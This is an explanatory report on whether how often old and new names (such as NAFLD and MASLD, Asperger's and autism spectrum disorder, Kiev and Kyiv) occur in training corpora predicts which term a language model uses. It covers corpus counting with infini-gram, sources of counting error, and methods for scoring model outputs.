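# Does the frequency of old and new terms in training text predict which term a language model uses?

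## Why a language model may keep using a replaced term

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of existing writing called its pretraining corpus. Names change while that writing accumulates: medical societies rename diseases, taxonomists move species from one genus to another, newspapers change the spelling of cities, and programmers replace one software function with another. A model may keep using the superseded term (the name or category that the responsible body or community has replaced) instead of the current one. One explanation is that the superseded term is more common in the pretraining corpus. No published study appears to have tested this from start to finish on reclassified scientific or diagnostic terms, so most of the evidence comes from related cases such as spelling, factual recall and program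 code.

### Three examples

In June 2023 a group led by three international liver associations replaced the term nonalcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD) with metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD). "Steatotic" means that fat has built up in the liver. *A multisociety Delphi consensus statement on new fatty liver disease nomenclature* (Rinella, Lazarus and colleagues, 2023) reports that the panel had 236 members from 56 countries and that most proposals needed 67% of the vote. Of the respondents, 61% considered "nonalcoholic" stigmatising and 66% considered "fatty" stigmatising. The definition also changed. Doctors had diagnosed NAFLD by ruling out heavy drinking and other causes, whereas MASLD requires at least one of five cardiometabolic risk factors, such as excess weight, high blood pressure or raised blood sugar. People who meet that requirement but drink more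 than the MASLD limit are now classed separately, under MetALD. Some people had already adopted a term proposed in 2020, metabolic dysfunction-associated fatty liver disease (MAFLD), so the literature contains three names for roughly the same condition.

Asperger's disorder, which Hans Asperger described in 1944, entered the American diagnostic manual of mental disorders in its fourth edition (DSM-IV) in 1994 and was removed in the fifth (DSM-5) in 2013 (Barahona-Corrêa and Filipe, *A Concise History of Asperger Syndrome*, 2016). DSM-5 replaced it and several neighbouring diagnoses with a single one, autism spectrum disorder. Researchers were already writing "autism spectrum disorders", in the plural, before 2013 (Oberman and Kaufmann, *Autism Spectrum Disorder Versus Autism Spectrum Disorders*, 2020). The World Health Organization's classification at the time, ICD-10, still kept the Asperger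 category, according to *Treating clients with Asperger's syndrome and autism* (2013).

English-language news organisations changed Kiev, based on the Russian form of the name, to Kyiv, based on the Ukrainian, during 2019. The Guardian switched in February (LB.ua, *The Guardian updates style guide to change Kiev to Kyiv*, 2019). The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, switched on 14 August (Kyiv Post, 2019), and the New York Times followed late in the year (Columbia Journalism Review, *Why Kiev is now Kyiv*, 2019). Wikipedia still redirected "Kyiv" to "Kiev" that December. AP kept the old spelling for chicken Kiev and for Kievan Rus, the early East Slavic state (Daniszewski, *An update on AP style on Kyiv*). It also asked reporters to mention the former spelling, so articles written under the new rule may contain both.

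### Four kinds of change

A renaming changes only a thing's name. *Named Entity Evolution Recognition on the Blogosphere* (Holzmann, Tahmasebi and Risse, 2017) describes how one word drops out of use and another takes over its sense. For example, Stalingrad became Volgograd in 1961. Kiev and Kyiv are another example, as are many species names. *Taxonomy Identifiers (TaxId) for Biodiversity Genomics* lists *Aglais io*, *Inachis io* and *Nymphalis io* as names for the same species, the European peacock butterfly.

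The other kinds are reclassifications, which move the boundaries of a category through a merger, a split, or a change of criteria. In a renaming, the set of cases that the old term covered, O, is identical to the set that the new term covers, N, so a writer can swap the terms in a true sentence about the thing without making it false.

In a merger, O covers only part of what N covers. Under the DSM-5 text reprinted in the Indiana Institute on Disability and Community's *Diagnostic Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, anyone with a well-established diagnosis of Asperger's disorder should receive a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder. But many people with autism spectrum disorder would never have had an Asperger diagnosis, so a prevalence figure for one group is wrong for the other.

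A split divides an old category into several new ones. For example, mycologists now divide the fungus *Coccidioides immitis* into *C. immitis* and *C. posadasii* (Wiederhold and Gibas, 2018, *From the Clinical Mycology Laboratory*). The old name survives with a narrower meaning, and readers can't tell from the name alone which meaning a writer intended. Wiederhold and Gibas also describe a proposal to split *Cryptococcus gattii* into five species, which would mean that the reference strain of the Vancouver epidemic is no longer *C. gattii*. Opponents considered that split premature. While such a dispute lasts, it is unclear whether any name has replaced another.

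When the criteria change, O and N overlap but are not identical. For fatty liver the overlap is large. Rinella and colleagues report that 98% of the NAFLD patients in a European registry would meet the MASLD criteria. Specialists disagree about how much the remaining 2% mat(ters). *Nutritional Interventions Targeting the Gut Microbiome in MASLD*, a review from 2026, treats the change as more than a new name and urges caution in applying older results to MASLD. *Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease*, from 2025, notes that the joint European guidelines use the two terms as synonyms. Treating them as synonyms is reasonable for statements about populations but can be wrong for a single patient. For example, someone with fat in the liver, none of the five risk factors and no other evident cause had NAFLD under the old definition but has "cryptogenic steatotic liver disease"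 under the new one.

Only a renaming produces two terms with the same meaning. *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (2014) covers only simple spelling changes, partly because competing variants are otherwise hard to identify. After a reclassification, the old term may still be the accurate one, as when describing a trial that enrolled NAFLD patients in 2015. A 2026 review, *The NLRP3 inflammasome in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, keeps NAFLD because most of the existing literature uses it. Even after a plain renaming, the old name is not always an error. *Leveraging the subgenus category to address monophyletic genus over-splitting* explains that, under the rules for naming bacteria, an earlier name stays legitimate and authors who disagree with a change may keep using the earlier name.

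### Pretraining and the frequency hypothesis

Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next would get a higher probability. Repeating this step many times produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests with suitable answers. The training cutoff is the date of the newest text in the training data. The model could not have learned a name coined after the cutoff during training, so the frequency of the two terms does not explain why it uses the old one.

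Next-token training gives a reason to expect that frequency matters. Suppose that either term could occur in a certain context and that a fraction q of such passages in the corpus has the superseded one. Training penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model assigns probability p to the superseded term and 1 − p to the current one, the average penalty is

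−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and this is smallest when p = q. An ideal model would therefore reproduce the shares in its training text. Let r be the count ratio, meaning occurrences of the current term divided by occurrences of the superseded term. If the context is typical of the whole corpus, q equals 1/(1 + r), and a count ratio of 0.25 gives the superseded term a probability of 0.8.

The software then chooses a word using these probabilities. If it sampled in proportion to them, it would print the old term in about four answers out of five. If it always picked the most likely word, it would print the old term every time, even if that term's share were only 55%. The general frequency hypothesis is weaker than the formula, because it requires only that a model be more likely to use a term when that term has a larger share of mentions in the training text.

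Spelling offers a parallel. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, looked for pairs of words with distinct British and American spellings in C4, the web corpus behind Google's T5 model. Both words were American in 74.6% of the pairs and both British in 14.7%. They then placed such pairs in neutral sentences and measured the probability T5 gave each spelling of the second word. After an American word, T5 gave the American spelling a probability of 0.86, compared with its share of 0.91 in C4. After a British word, it gave the American spelling 0.39, compared with 0.38 in C4. These results are close to what the formula predicts if spellings are counted within the right context. However, when ten neutral words separated the pair, T5 gave the British spelling after a British word only 0.52, compared with 0.73 in C4. T5 is a small model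 by present standards, and British spelling is not a superseded form of American spelling, so the results apply to renamed diseases only by analogy.

Ukrainian is a closer comparison because an authority prescribes one expression while many speakers use another. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) tested 46 items on calques, which are expressions copied from another language. Models did well on most items, with a median score of 0.888, but scored below 0.5 on seven, where they preferred the form that speakers actually use. Everyday speech is only a proxy for the training text, so this result is consistent with the frequency hypothesis but does not test it.

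### Rival explanations

A simple count gives a sentence from 1995 the same weight as one from 2025, so an old term can remain more frequent in the total long after writers stop using it. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) finds that writers adopted new spellings suddenly after formal regulation. But if writers used an old term for twenty years, all switched on one day, and kept producing the same amount of text each year, the new term would need another twenty years to match the old term's total. If models followed that total, the lag between an official change and models mostly using the current term would be very long. Developers may give newer text more influence than its raw count implies, by repeating it or placing it late in training. This is called recency weighting, and it could shorten the lag considerably. A short lag would therefore point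 to recency weighting, or simply to a growing volume of text.

Instruction tuning may also affect which term a model uses. It involves far fewer examples than the training corpus, but they come late in training and show the model what an answer should look like. If the examples use current clinical vocabulary, an assistant may write "MASLD" where its base model would have written "NAFLD". Examples that carelessly use old terms could have the opposite effect. Two results make such a late shift plausible, although neither involves instruction tuning. Nielsen and colleagues trained T5 further on text with a corrected balance of spellings, and the probability of an American spelling after an American word fell from 0.86 to 0.66. In the Ukrainian study, accuracy on the standard phrase for "to give an example" was 0.36 in multilingual models and 1.00 in models adapted to Ukrainian. Both results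 could equally be effects of how often each form appears in the later text.

A question that contains "Asperger's" makes that word more likely in the reply, regardless of how often each term appears in the training text. Similarly, a British word made a second British spelling more likely in T5. A test of unprompted use therefore needs questions that contain neither term.

Finally, the model may have learned that the term was replaced. A phrase such as "Kyiv, formerly Kiev" adds one to each count and barely changes the ratio, but it makes explicit which name is current. A modest number of such statements might influence the model's choice of term more than many plain mentions do. These explanations can all be true at once, but researchers can partly separate them by comparing a base model with its tuned version, rewording the question, or training on the same text in a different order.

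### Use, knowledge and criteria

A model may use an old term even when it can supply the new one. It may write "NAFLD" when a user asks about fat in the liver without naming the disease, yet answer correctly that NAFLD is now called MASLD when asked for the current name. It may also use the new term without applying the current criteria correctly. For example, the NAFLD definition excluded a woman with type 2 diabetes and fat in her liver who drinks 200 grams of alcohol a week. The MAFLD proposal of 2020 included her because it set no limit on drinking. The 2023 scheme places her under MetALD, which for women covers 140 to 350 grams a week, so a model that classifies her under MASLD is wrong even though the term is current.

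The frequency hypothesis is mainly about which term a model uses unprompted. It does not directly predict how a model applies a term's criteria, because counting names does not measure how often the text explains what they cover. A pure renaming, such as Kiev to Kyiv, has no criteria to apply, so only the model's use and knowledge of the terms can be tested.

### People lag too

Professionals show the same gap between knowing a new term and using it. Kidd, Halliday and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes of Australasian Clinicians and Laboratory Staff to Changing Fungal Nomenclature*, surveyed 92 laboratories and 217 clinicians in Australia and New Zealand in 2021. Of the laboratories, 93.5% were aware of recent changes to fungal names, but only 72.8% had adopted them. For the yeast *Candida krusei*, now *Pichia kudriavzevii*, 73.9% of laboratories said they would report the new name with the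 old one in brackets, and 21.7% the old name alone. Of the clinicians, 79.7% knew of the changes, and 94% wanted both names on reports.

The old name still helped these readers interpret a report. When a report on an abscess gave *Nakaseomyces glabrata* with its former name, *Candida glabrata*, 73.3% of clinicians considered the finding significant, compared with 38.2% when a report gave *Pichia kudriavzevii* without its former name. The two reports concerned different yeasts, so the missing name may not account for the whole gap. More than 70% of the clinicians were infection specialists, and a broader sample might have been less familiar with the new names.

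Some of the delay is institutional. Laboratories complained that their identification equipment still used old names, which Kidd and colleagues attribute largely to regulatory requirements. Wiederhold and Gibas report that an international working group recommended changing names more slowly for clinical use. Text written in such settings adds to the count of the old name long after the official change. Pressure can shorten the delay. The Australasian quality programme marks laboratories down for using a name more than a year after the programme declares it obsolete, and its records show that the rate of obsolete names fell from 43% to under 1% in two years.

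## Counting old and new terms in training text

Testing whether frequency predicts which term a model uses starts with counting how often the old and new terms occur in its training text. Most companies keep that text private, so exact counts are possible only for open models whose developers release the data. For those models, search tools can now count a phrase in several trillion tokens in less than a second. The tools' accuracy for reclassified terms is inferred from work on drug names, paper titles and other phrases.

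### How infini-gram counts a phrase

The program infini-gram sorts a corpus once and can then count any phrase on request, without storing a table of every phrase and its count. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table of five-token phrases alone would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and that the size grows almost exponentially as phrases get longer.

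The sorted list is called a suffix array. A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end, so a text of N tokens has N suffixes. The program puts the suffixes in order and records only where each one starts. Take the text "Kiev was Kiev until Kiev became Kyiv" and treat each word as one token. Its suffixes, in alphabetical order, are:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
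| 1 | 6 | became Kyiv |
| 2 | 5 | Kiev became Kyiv |
| 3 | 3 | Kiev until Kiev became Kyiv |
| 4 | 1 | Kiev was Kiev until Kiev became Kyiv |
| 5 | 7 | Kyiv |
| 6 | 4 | until Kiev became Kyiv |
| 7 | 2 | was Kiev until Kiev became Kyiv |

Because the list is in order, all suffixes that begin with the same phrase are in one block. To count "Kiev", the program needs to find only the first row of the block and the first row after it. It finds both by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list that could contain the answer. Row 4, in the middle, begins with "Kiev", so the block starts there or higher up. Row 2 also begins with "Kiev" but row 1 begins with "became", so the block starts at row 2. Row 6 begins with "until" and row 5 with "Kyiv", so row 5 is the first row after the block. The count is 5 − 2 = 3. The same procedure gives 6 − 5 = 1 for "Kyiv", so the count ratio of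 this text is 1/3. The procedure also works for longer phrases, such as "Kiev became", which begins only row 2 and so has a count of 1.

Searching a sorted list of a trillion rows takes about 40 halvings, and doubling the corpus adds one more. The real index sorts numerical codes for tokens instead of words and uses seven bytes per token: two for the token and five for the position. Liu and colleagues needed about two days on one large computer to index RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. After that, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

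### Corpora that anyone can search

Several finished indexes are open to queries over the internet. The list in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, a documentation page, includes these:

| Corpus | Tokens | Documents | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 4.58 trillion | 3.08 billion | Main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion | 2.95 billion | Filtered web pages for open models |
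| Dolma v1.7 | 2.60 trillion | 3.40 billion | Pretraining corpus of an earlier OLMo |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion | 0.93 billion | General open corpus |
| The Pile (training part) | 383 billion | 211 million | Pretraining corpus of Pythia |
| C4 (training part) | 198 billion | 365 million | Pretraining corpus of T5 |

OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its training data. The OLMo-mix-1124 index is a nearly complete record of the text OLMo 2 learned from. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that the OLMo 2 models it used finished pretraining with a short stage on a separate mix, which the index leaves out. Other indexes, named after the finished OLMo 2 assistants, hold about 35 billion more tokens and presumably cover later stages.

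Some researchers have searched Dolma v1.7 instead. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used it to find documents that might have influenced OLMo 2. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used it to count phrases, and calls its rates for OLMo 2 approximate because Dolma v1.7 is only a proxy for the model's real training mixture. The two corpora differ in size by almost two trillion tokens, so their ratios of old to new terms could differ too.

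The training data for Olmo 3, the next generation, is harder to search. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) gives no frequency results for Olmo 3 because infini-gram offered no access to its data, and in June 2026 infini-gram still listed no Olmo 3 index. The data is public, however, and the pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, has about 9.3 trillion tokens, according to an Ai2 announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Ai2's download page, *olmo 3 pre training*, offers both the pools of documents that the institute considered and mixes that it used. A researcher needs the mixes, because a count in a pool may include text that the model was not trained on.

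Researchers can count terms in Olmo 3's training text. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 653 drug names occur in the training corpus of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Of these names, 37 never occur and 28 occur at least a million times each. Ai2 also runs OlmoTrace, which uses infini-gram to find training passages that match a model's answer word for word. It is for looking at documents rather than counting terms. When Willison tried it on an answer about himself, none of the documents it highlighted looked relevant.

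The corpus must also contain text from after the change. C4 dates from 2019 and the Pile from 2020, so neither can contain MASLD, a term from 2023. C4 can hold little text from after the Associated Press's switch to Kyiv. For newer terms, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* describes a related tool that searches the monthly snapshots made from January to July 2025 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages. Each snapshot has between 2.4 and 3.0 billion documents. A snapshot contains pages that were online that month, regardless of when they were written, so a page from 2009 can appear in the July 2025 snapshot. Developers also filter out much of a snapshot before training a model on it.

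### Occurrences, documents and co-occurrences

A basic infini-gram query counts occurrences, so an article that contains "NAFLD" 60 times adds 60 to the count, while a document count would add one. The document count may be better for predicting which term a model uses unprompted. An author who has written "NAFLD" once will almost certainly write it again in the same article, and a model can predict the later uses from the first. Only the first use shows which term the author chose before either term had appeared. Training adjusts the model at every token, however, which seems to favor counting occurrences, so a careful study would report both.

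Neither count separates passages by subject, but the spelling results for T5 suggest that a term's share in similar passages matters more than its share in the whole corpus. Researchers can approximate the share in similar passages by counting a term only where it appears near words related to its subject, such as "Kyiv" near "capital".

*Counting Clues* (2025) used infini-gram to count how often a candidate diagnosis occurs, and how often it occurs near a medical concept, in both Dolma v1.7 and RedPajama. By default, infini-gram finds two phrases together only if they are no more than 100 tokens apart, though users can raise this limit to 1,000, as *Counting Clues* did. If one of the phrases has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the count from a random sample of documents. Users can raise that threshold to 500,000. The developers warn that the sampling can return zero even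 for simple pairs such as "birds" and "oil". *Counting Clues* also found that a query can join at most four alternative phrases, so a term with many spellings needs several queries.

Estimated counts are a particular problem for a ratio. A common old term may exceed the threshold above which counts are estimated while a rare new term does not, so the ratio would compare an estimate with an exact count.

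### Stand-ins for the training text

When a developer keeps the training text private, researchers can substitute other collections. Google Books n-grams is a public set of yearly phrase counts from about 150 billion words of scanned books. It goes back centuries, so it can show when a name started to decline. But scanning errors corrupt some words, and some books have the wrong date. A widely read book counts no more than an obscure one. The set only covers phrases of up to five words, which excludes "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified", another diagnosis that DSM-5 merged into autism spectrum disorder. Books also make up only a small part of most training corpora, and any edition that ends in 2022 is too early for MASLD.

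Dated news archives are more current. The NOW corpus has about 20.4 billion words of news and web text from 2010 onwards and grows by 8 to 10 million words a day. But newsrooms follow stylebooks, so news text may switch to a new term almost as soon as a stylebook changes, while the rest of the web keeps using the old one. News counts would then overstate how far "Kyiv" had spread in a training corpus.

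Journal archives probably have the opposite weakness for medical terms, since they overrepresent specialists who know the new name. OpenAlex's *Get N-grams* describes a service that provides phrase counts from the full texts of scholarly works. These counts would suit names of diseases and species, but the service appears to be no longer running.

Search-engine hit counts are the easiest counts to obtain but the least reliable. They are estimates that can change from one day to the next, and they describe the engine's index rather than any model's training text. In *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used Google result counts to measure frequency when they selected new dictionary words for a test of language models. They counted only exact matches from before the period in which they collected the words. They needed only to separate rare terms from common ones, and a rough estimate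 is good enough for that, though not for distinguishing a count ratio of 0.8 from one of 1.2.

Dated collections still have one advantage over most training corpora: they show how usage changed from year to year. Comparisons between years should use occurrences per million words, because years with more text will contain more occurrences of almost every word. The count ratio doesn't need this correction, since both terms are counted in the same text and its size cancels out.

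### Asking a model about frequency

*CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, a page from the website English-Corpora.org, tested whether GPT-4o and Google's Gemini can report how common a term is by checking their claims against several corpora of dated texts. In the first check, the models judged whether each of 36 adjectives had become more common, less common or neither over roughly the past century. GPT-4o disagreed with a corpus of American English from the 1820s to the 2010s on two words, and Gemini disagreed on five.

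The models did worse on recent declines, which matter most for superseded terms. Of the eight adjectives that became less frequent in the NOW corpus between 2010 and 2024, GPT-4o identified two as declining and Gemini identified one. Both were right about all eight adjectives that had become more frequent. The models showed the same bias on television dialogue, where GPT-4o was wrong about two of 30 declining words and Gemini about seven, but neither was wrong about any of the 30 rising words. *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs* suggests that the models may rely on raw totals, which grow simply because there is more recent text.

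Another test was to name the decade in which a word first became much more common. GPT-4o's first answers were wrong by an average of 14 years for words with an obvious link to history, such as "plutonium", and 28 years for words without one, such as "workflow". A model that relied on word counts should have done about equally well on both groups, so the answers probably drew on general knowledge of history. The samples are small and both models are now old. Still, a model's own estimate is a poor substitute for a count, and using it to predict that model's choice of term would be circular.

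### Errors in the counts

A search for an exact phrase misses text that differs by a single character. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* looked for copies of sentences from books and found that a curly quotation mark or a different line break was enough to prevent a match. A count of whole sentences is therefore a minimum. A count of a short term can also be too high, because the search finds the same letters used with another meaning.

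A term can have several spellings, which need to be counted together. "Nonalcoholic" also appears as "non-alcoholic" and "Non-alcoholic", and "Asperger's" may have a straight apostrophe, a curly one or none. *Who Put the I in AI?* searched for each phrase with both kinds of apostrophe, and with and without an initial capital, and added the results. The same approach works for renamed things if the researcher lists the variants of both terms before looking at any model's answers.

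The two search tools also treat the ends of words differently. infini-gram only finds matches that line up with token boundaries, so a search for "Kiev" includes "Kievan" only if the software splits "Kievan" after "Kiev". infini-gram mini matches characters, so it always includes "Kievan". Most infini-gram indexes split text into tokens the way Meta's Llama 2 does, but OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 share a different method, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), so the tokens in those indexes are not exactly the ones these models were trained on.

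**Abbreviations.** An article typically introduces "nonalcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD)" once and then uses only the abbreviation. If the abbreviation appears 60 more times, the count is 1 for the full name, 61 for the abbreviation, and 62 for both together. Any of these counts gives a reasonable ratio between the old and new terms if authors treat the newer name, "MASLD", in the same way. They fail when only one of the terms has a usable abbreviation. "Asperger's" has no short form as common as "ASD", which can mean either autism spectrum disorder or atrial septal defect, a heart condition. Leaving out "ASD" lowers the count of the current term, and including it adds mentions of the heart condition. Biologists create a similar problem when they shorten *Candida krusei* to *C. krusei*.

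A count of "autism" includes every occurrence of "autism spectrum disorder". Similarly, "fatty liver disease" is part of the full names of both NAFLD and MAFLD. To count the shorter term on its own, a researcher has to subtract the count of each longer phrase that contains it, including all spelling variants.

Some old terms have other meanings. "Kiev" can also refer to a chicken dish, and "Asperger" to Hans Asperger himself. Requiring a subject word nearby removes some of these cases, but it also removes correct ones that lack one.

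Quotations and references can add to the count of an old term. A paper from 2026 may use "MASLD" throughout and still cite thirty older papers with "NAFLD" in their titles, which adds thirty to the count of the old term. A model does learn from those titles, but they are evidence of how models learn to write references, not of what doctors now call the disease. Whether to count them depends on the kind of answer the study will score.

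Long phrases, such as the titles of Cochrane's medical reviews, rarely have a second meaning, but searches miss them more easily. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) searched for 6,048 academic papers by title and first author. Average counts rose steadily with the number of citations, and a fresh sample of papers showed the same pattern, but a different query format gave much lower averages. The study concludes that such counts are an unreliable and impractical measure of how prevalent a paper is in the corpus. That is probably too pessimistic for short terms, because copies of them have fewer places to differ. The effect of the query format is still a good reason to calculate a ratio with several reasonable lists of variants. If the current term is more common under one list and less common under another, the counts can't support a prediction.

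A count of zero needs to be checked because, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* notes, a failed or badly formed query can also return nothing. Searching for a phrase that is certain to be in the corpus shows whether the service is working.

The most useful general check is to read a sample of the matches. infini-gram can retrieve the document containing any match. The sample should be random because matches are sorted by the words that follow, so the first 200 for "Kiev" might all continue in nearly the same way.

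### Sentences that contain both names

Phrases such as "Kyiv, formerly known as Kiev" barely change the ratio of new to old terms when both are common, but they can change it a lot when the new term is rare. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 mentions of the old term and 100 of the new one, a ratio of 0.1. Adding 50 such phrases would raise the ratio to 150/1,050, or about 0.14, even though no writer had stopped using the old term.

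Wikipedia is a likely source of such sentences because editors who follow its guidelines mention former official names early in an article. In *Insights into Entity Name Evolution on Wikipedia*, Holzmann and Risse (2017) took lists of name changes from the English Wikipedia of February 2014 and found 918 changes that had both a date and a matching article. In 572 cases (62.3%), the article contained the old name, the new name and the year of the change. All three appeared in one sentence in 226 cases, about a quarter of the 918. The median distance between them was one sentence.

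These figures probably understate how often the two names appear together, because a sentence with both names but no year did not meet the requirement. But the program matched only words and years, so a long article could pass without describing the change. The lists covered only places, and diseases and species may differ. Holzmann and Risse also did not measure how often such sentences occur in a whole web corpus.

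Researchers can find sentences that mention both the old and new names by searching for the two within a few tokens of each other. Reporting these sentences separately makes more sense than deleting them, because a model may learn from them which name is current.

### Why a merger has no single count ratio

When one diagnosis is merged into another, as Asperger's was into autism, many mentions of the new term concern people whom the old term never covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 mentions of "Asperger's" and 10,000 of "autism spectrum disorder". The ratio of new to old mentions is 10. But if only 1,500 of the 10,000 concern people who would have met the Asperger criteria, the relevant ratio is 1.5. If the researcher instead counts every mention of "autism" as the current term and finds 50,000, the ratio is 50. A model that reproduced these ratios exactly would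 use the old term in 40% of answers at a ratio of 1.5 and in 2% at a ratio of 50. Changing the search phrase can't solve this problem, because the correct count depends on whom each passage is about.

Some of the apparent evidence for the new term also predates the 2013 change, because researchers were already using "autism spectrum disorders" as a heading that included Asperger's. Some people who received the old diagnosis still use it to describe themselves, which differs from a doctor using an outdated category.

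One option is to add up the counts for all the diagnoses that DSM-5 merged and compare the total with the count for "autism spectrum disorder". This ratio is better defined, but it describes the whole group of diagnoses, not Asperger's in particular. Another option is to read a random sample of passages with the new term and estimate how many concern people whom the old term would have covered. If 30 of 200 passages did, the estimate would be 15%, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. In the invented example, the ratio would then be between 1 and 2. Many passages would not contain enough detail to classify, so the real uncertainty would be larger. It seems safer to test the frequency hypothesis on plain renamings first and to treat mergers separately.

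### Why accumulated text lags behind usage

The following derivation extends the earlier example in which all writers switch terms on one day. It is an illustration with simplified assumptions and not a measurement. If writers used the old term for A years and the yearly volume of text is constant, the count ratio t years after the switch is

r = t / A,

which reaches 1 when t = A.

Growth in the amount of text shortens the delay considerably. Let the yearly volume be V at the moment of the switch and let it grow continuously at rate g, as it has done since the distant past. Adding up all earlier years gives a total of V/g for the old term. The new term accumulates V(e^(gt) − 1)/g in t years. Dividing the two gives

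r = e^(gt) − 1,

which reaches 1 when t = ln 2 / g. At g = 0.2, or about 22% more text each year, the new term overtakes after about 3.5 years. At g = 0.05 it takes almost 14. If the old term was in use for only A years, the time is ln(2 − e^(−gA))/g, which for A = 20 and g = 0.05 comes to 9.8 years.

Real writers don't all switch on one day. Suppose instead that the new term's share of new text rises in a straight line from zero to 100% over D years. With constant volume, it overtakes after A + D years. With growth, and provided that it overtakes after the transition has ended, the time is

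t = ln[2(e^(gD) − 1)/(gD)] / g.

For g = 0.2 and D = 5, this is 6.2 years instead of 3.5. The table shows the new term's share of all accumulated mentions under three sets of assumptions.

| Years after the change | Constant volume, old term used for 20 years, sudden switch | Growth of 0.2, sudden switch | Growth of 0.2, five-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 33% | 7% |
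| 5 | 20% | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 33% | 86% | 77% |
| 20 | 50% | 98% | 97% |

In the five-year transition, everyone writing in year five uses the new term, but it makes up only 37% of the accumulated text. A model that matched the totals would still use the old term more often. For MASLD, a corpus that ended in June 2025 would extend two years past the change. The old term would have 67% of mentions if the switch had been sudden, or 93% if a five-year transition were still under way.

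Several things could make the real delay longer or shorter. References to old papers keep adding to the old term's count after the change. Some old web pages disappear, and editors update others. Developers filter the text and may repeat some sources during training, so the model may have been trained on an indexed document several times or not at all. With a dated archive, a researcher could estimate g and D for each pair of terms, predict the share at a model's training cutoff, and check that prediction against the count in the model's own corpus.

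## Scoring the answers and comparing them with the counts

After calculating a count ratio for each pair of terms, a researcher measures how often a model uses the current term and tests whether the ratios predict it. The methods here come from research on word order, spelling, factual questions and multiple-choice tests, so it is an inference that they also work for renamed diseases or species.

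### Four ways to measure a model's choice

**Probability.** The most direct method is to give a base model the start of a neutral sentence, such as "The capital of Ukraine is", and read off the probability of each term. The model's share for the current term is then

P(current) = p(current) / (p(current) + p(old)).

If the model gives "Kyiv" a probability of 0.30 and "Kiev" 0.50, the share for "Kyiv" is 0.375 of their combined probability. The remaining 0.20 goes to other continuations, such as "a" or "one". A study should also report the sum of the two probabilities, because the share is not very informative if that sum is only 0.02.

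Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, used this method to compare phrases such as "radio and television" with "television and radio". They put "Next item:" before each phrase so that the first word also had a context. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, used four kinds of opening. One led into the phrase, one presented it as the more common wording, one presented it as what people habitually say, and one asked for the conventional order. They combined the results so that no single opening determined the outcome.

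Many commercial services don't reveal a model's probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the model the same question many times, let it answer freely, and count the answers that use each term. This takes more work, and the result is only an estimate. If a term's true share is 0.25, a sample of 100 answers has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sampled several answers to each question and used a second model to group those with the same meaning. Grouping by meaning works for facts, but it would put "Kyiv" and "Kiev" in the same group, so a study of terms has to group answers by wording.

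Researchers can also use forced choice, where they list both terms and ask the model to pick one. The answers are easy to score, but they may differ from what the model would write on its own. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions without options and kept the 1,529 correct answers. They then asked the same questions with four options, and the models chose correctly only 52% of the time.

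All three wrong options had more Wikipedia page views than the right one, so almost any error had to go to a more popular option. The 99.8% of errors that Abdallah and colleagues report doing so is therefore weak evidence for their view that the errors are largely due to popularity. A better test is to compare accuracy with random and popular wrong options. When popular wrong options replaced random ones, Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly changed (44.9% to 45.5%), but Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 65.1% to 58.7%. Popularity therefore seems to matter for some models, and the multiple-choice format probably explains much of the drop in the smaller ones.

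Models may also favour an option because of its letter or position. *RBCorr* (2026) estimates this bias from the average probability of each response over a balanced set of questions and corrects for it. With only two terms, it is simpler to ask every question twice, reversing the order of the terms the second time.

A direct question such as "What is NAFLD now called?" tests whether the model knows the current term, not whether it uses it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares probabilities with answers to three kinds of question about language and concludes that the answers can't replace the probabilities. Direct questions are still useful as a second measurement, because a correct answer can rule out ignorance of the new name as the reason the model uses the old one.

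### Terms of unequal length

A term's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer terms tend to have lower totals. One common remedy is to take the geometric mean, as *LUMOS* (2026) does for answers to factual questions:

P_norm = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

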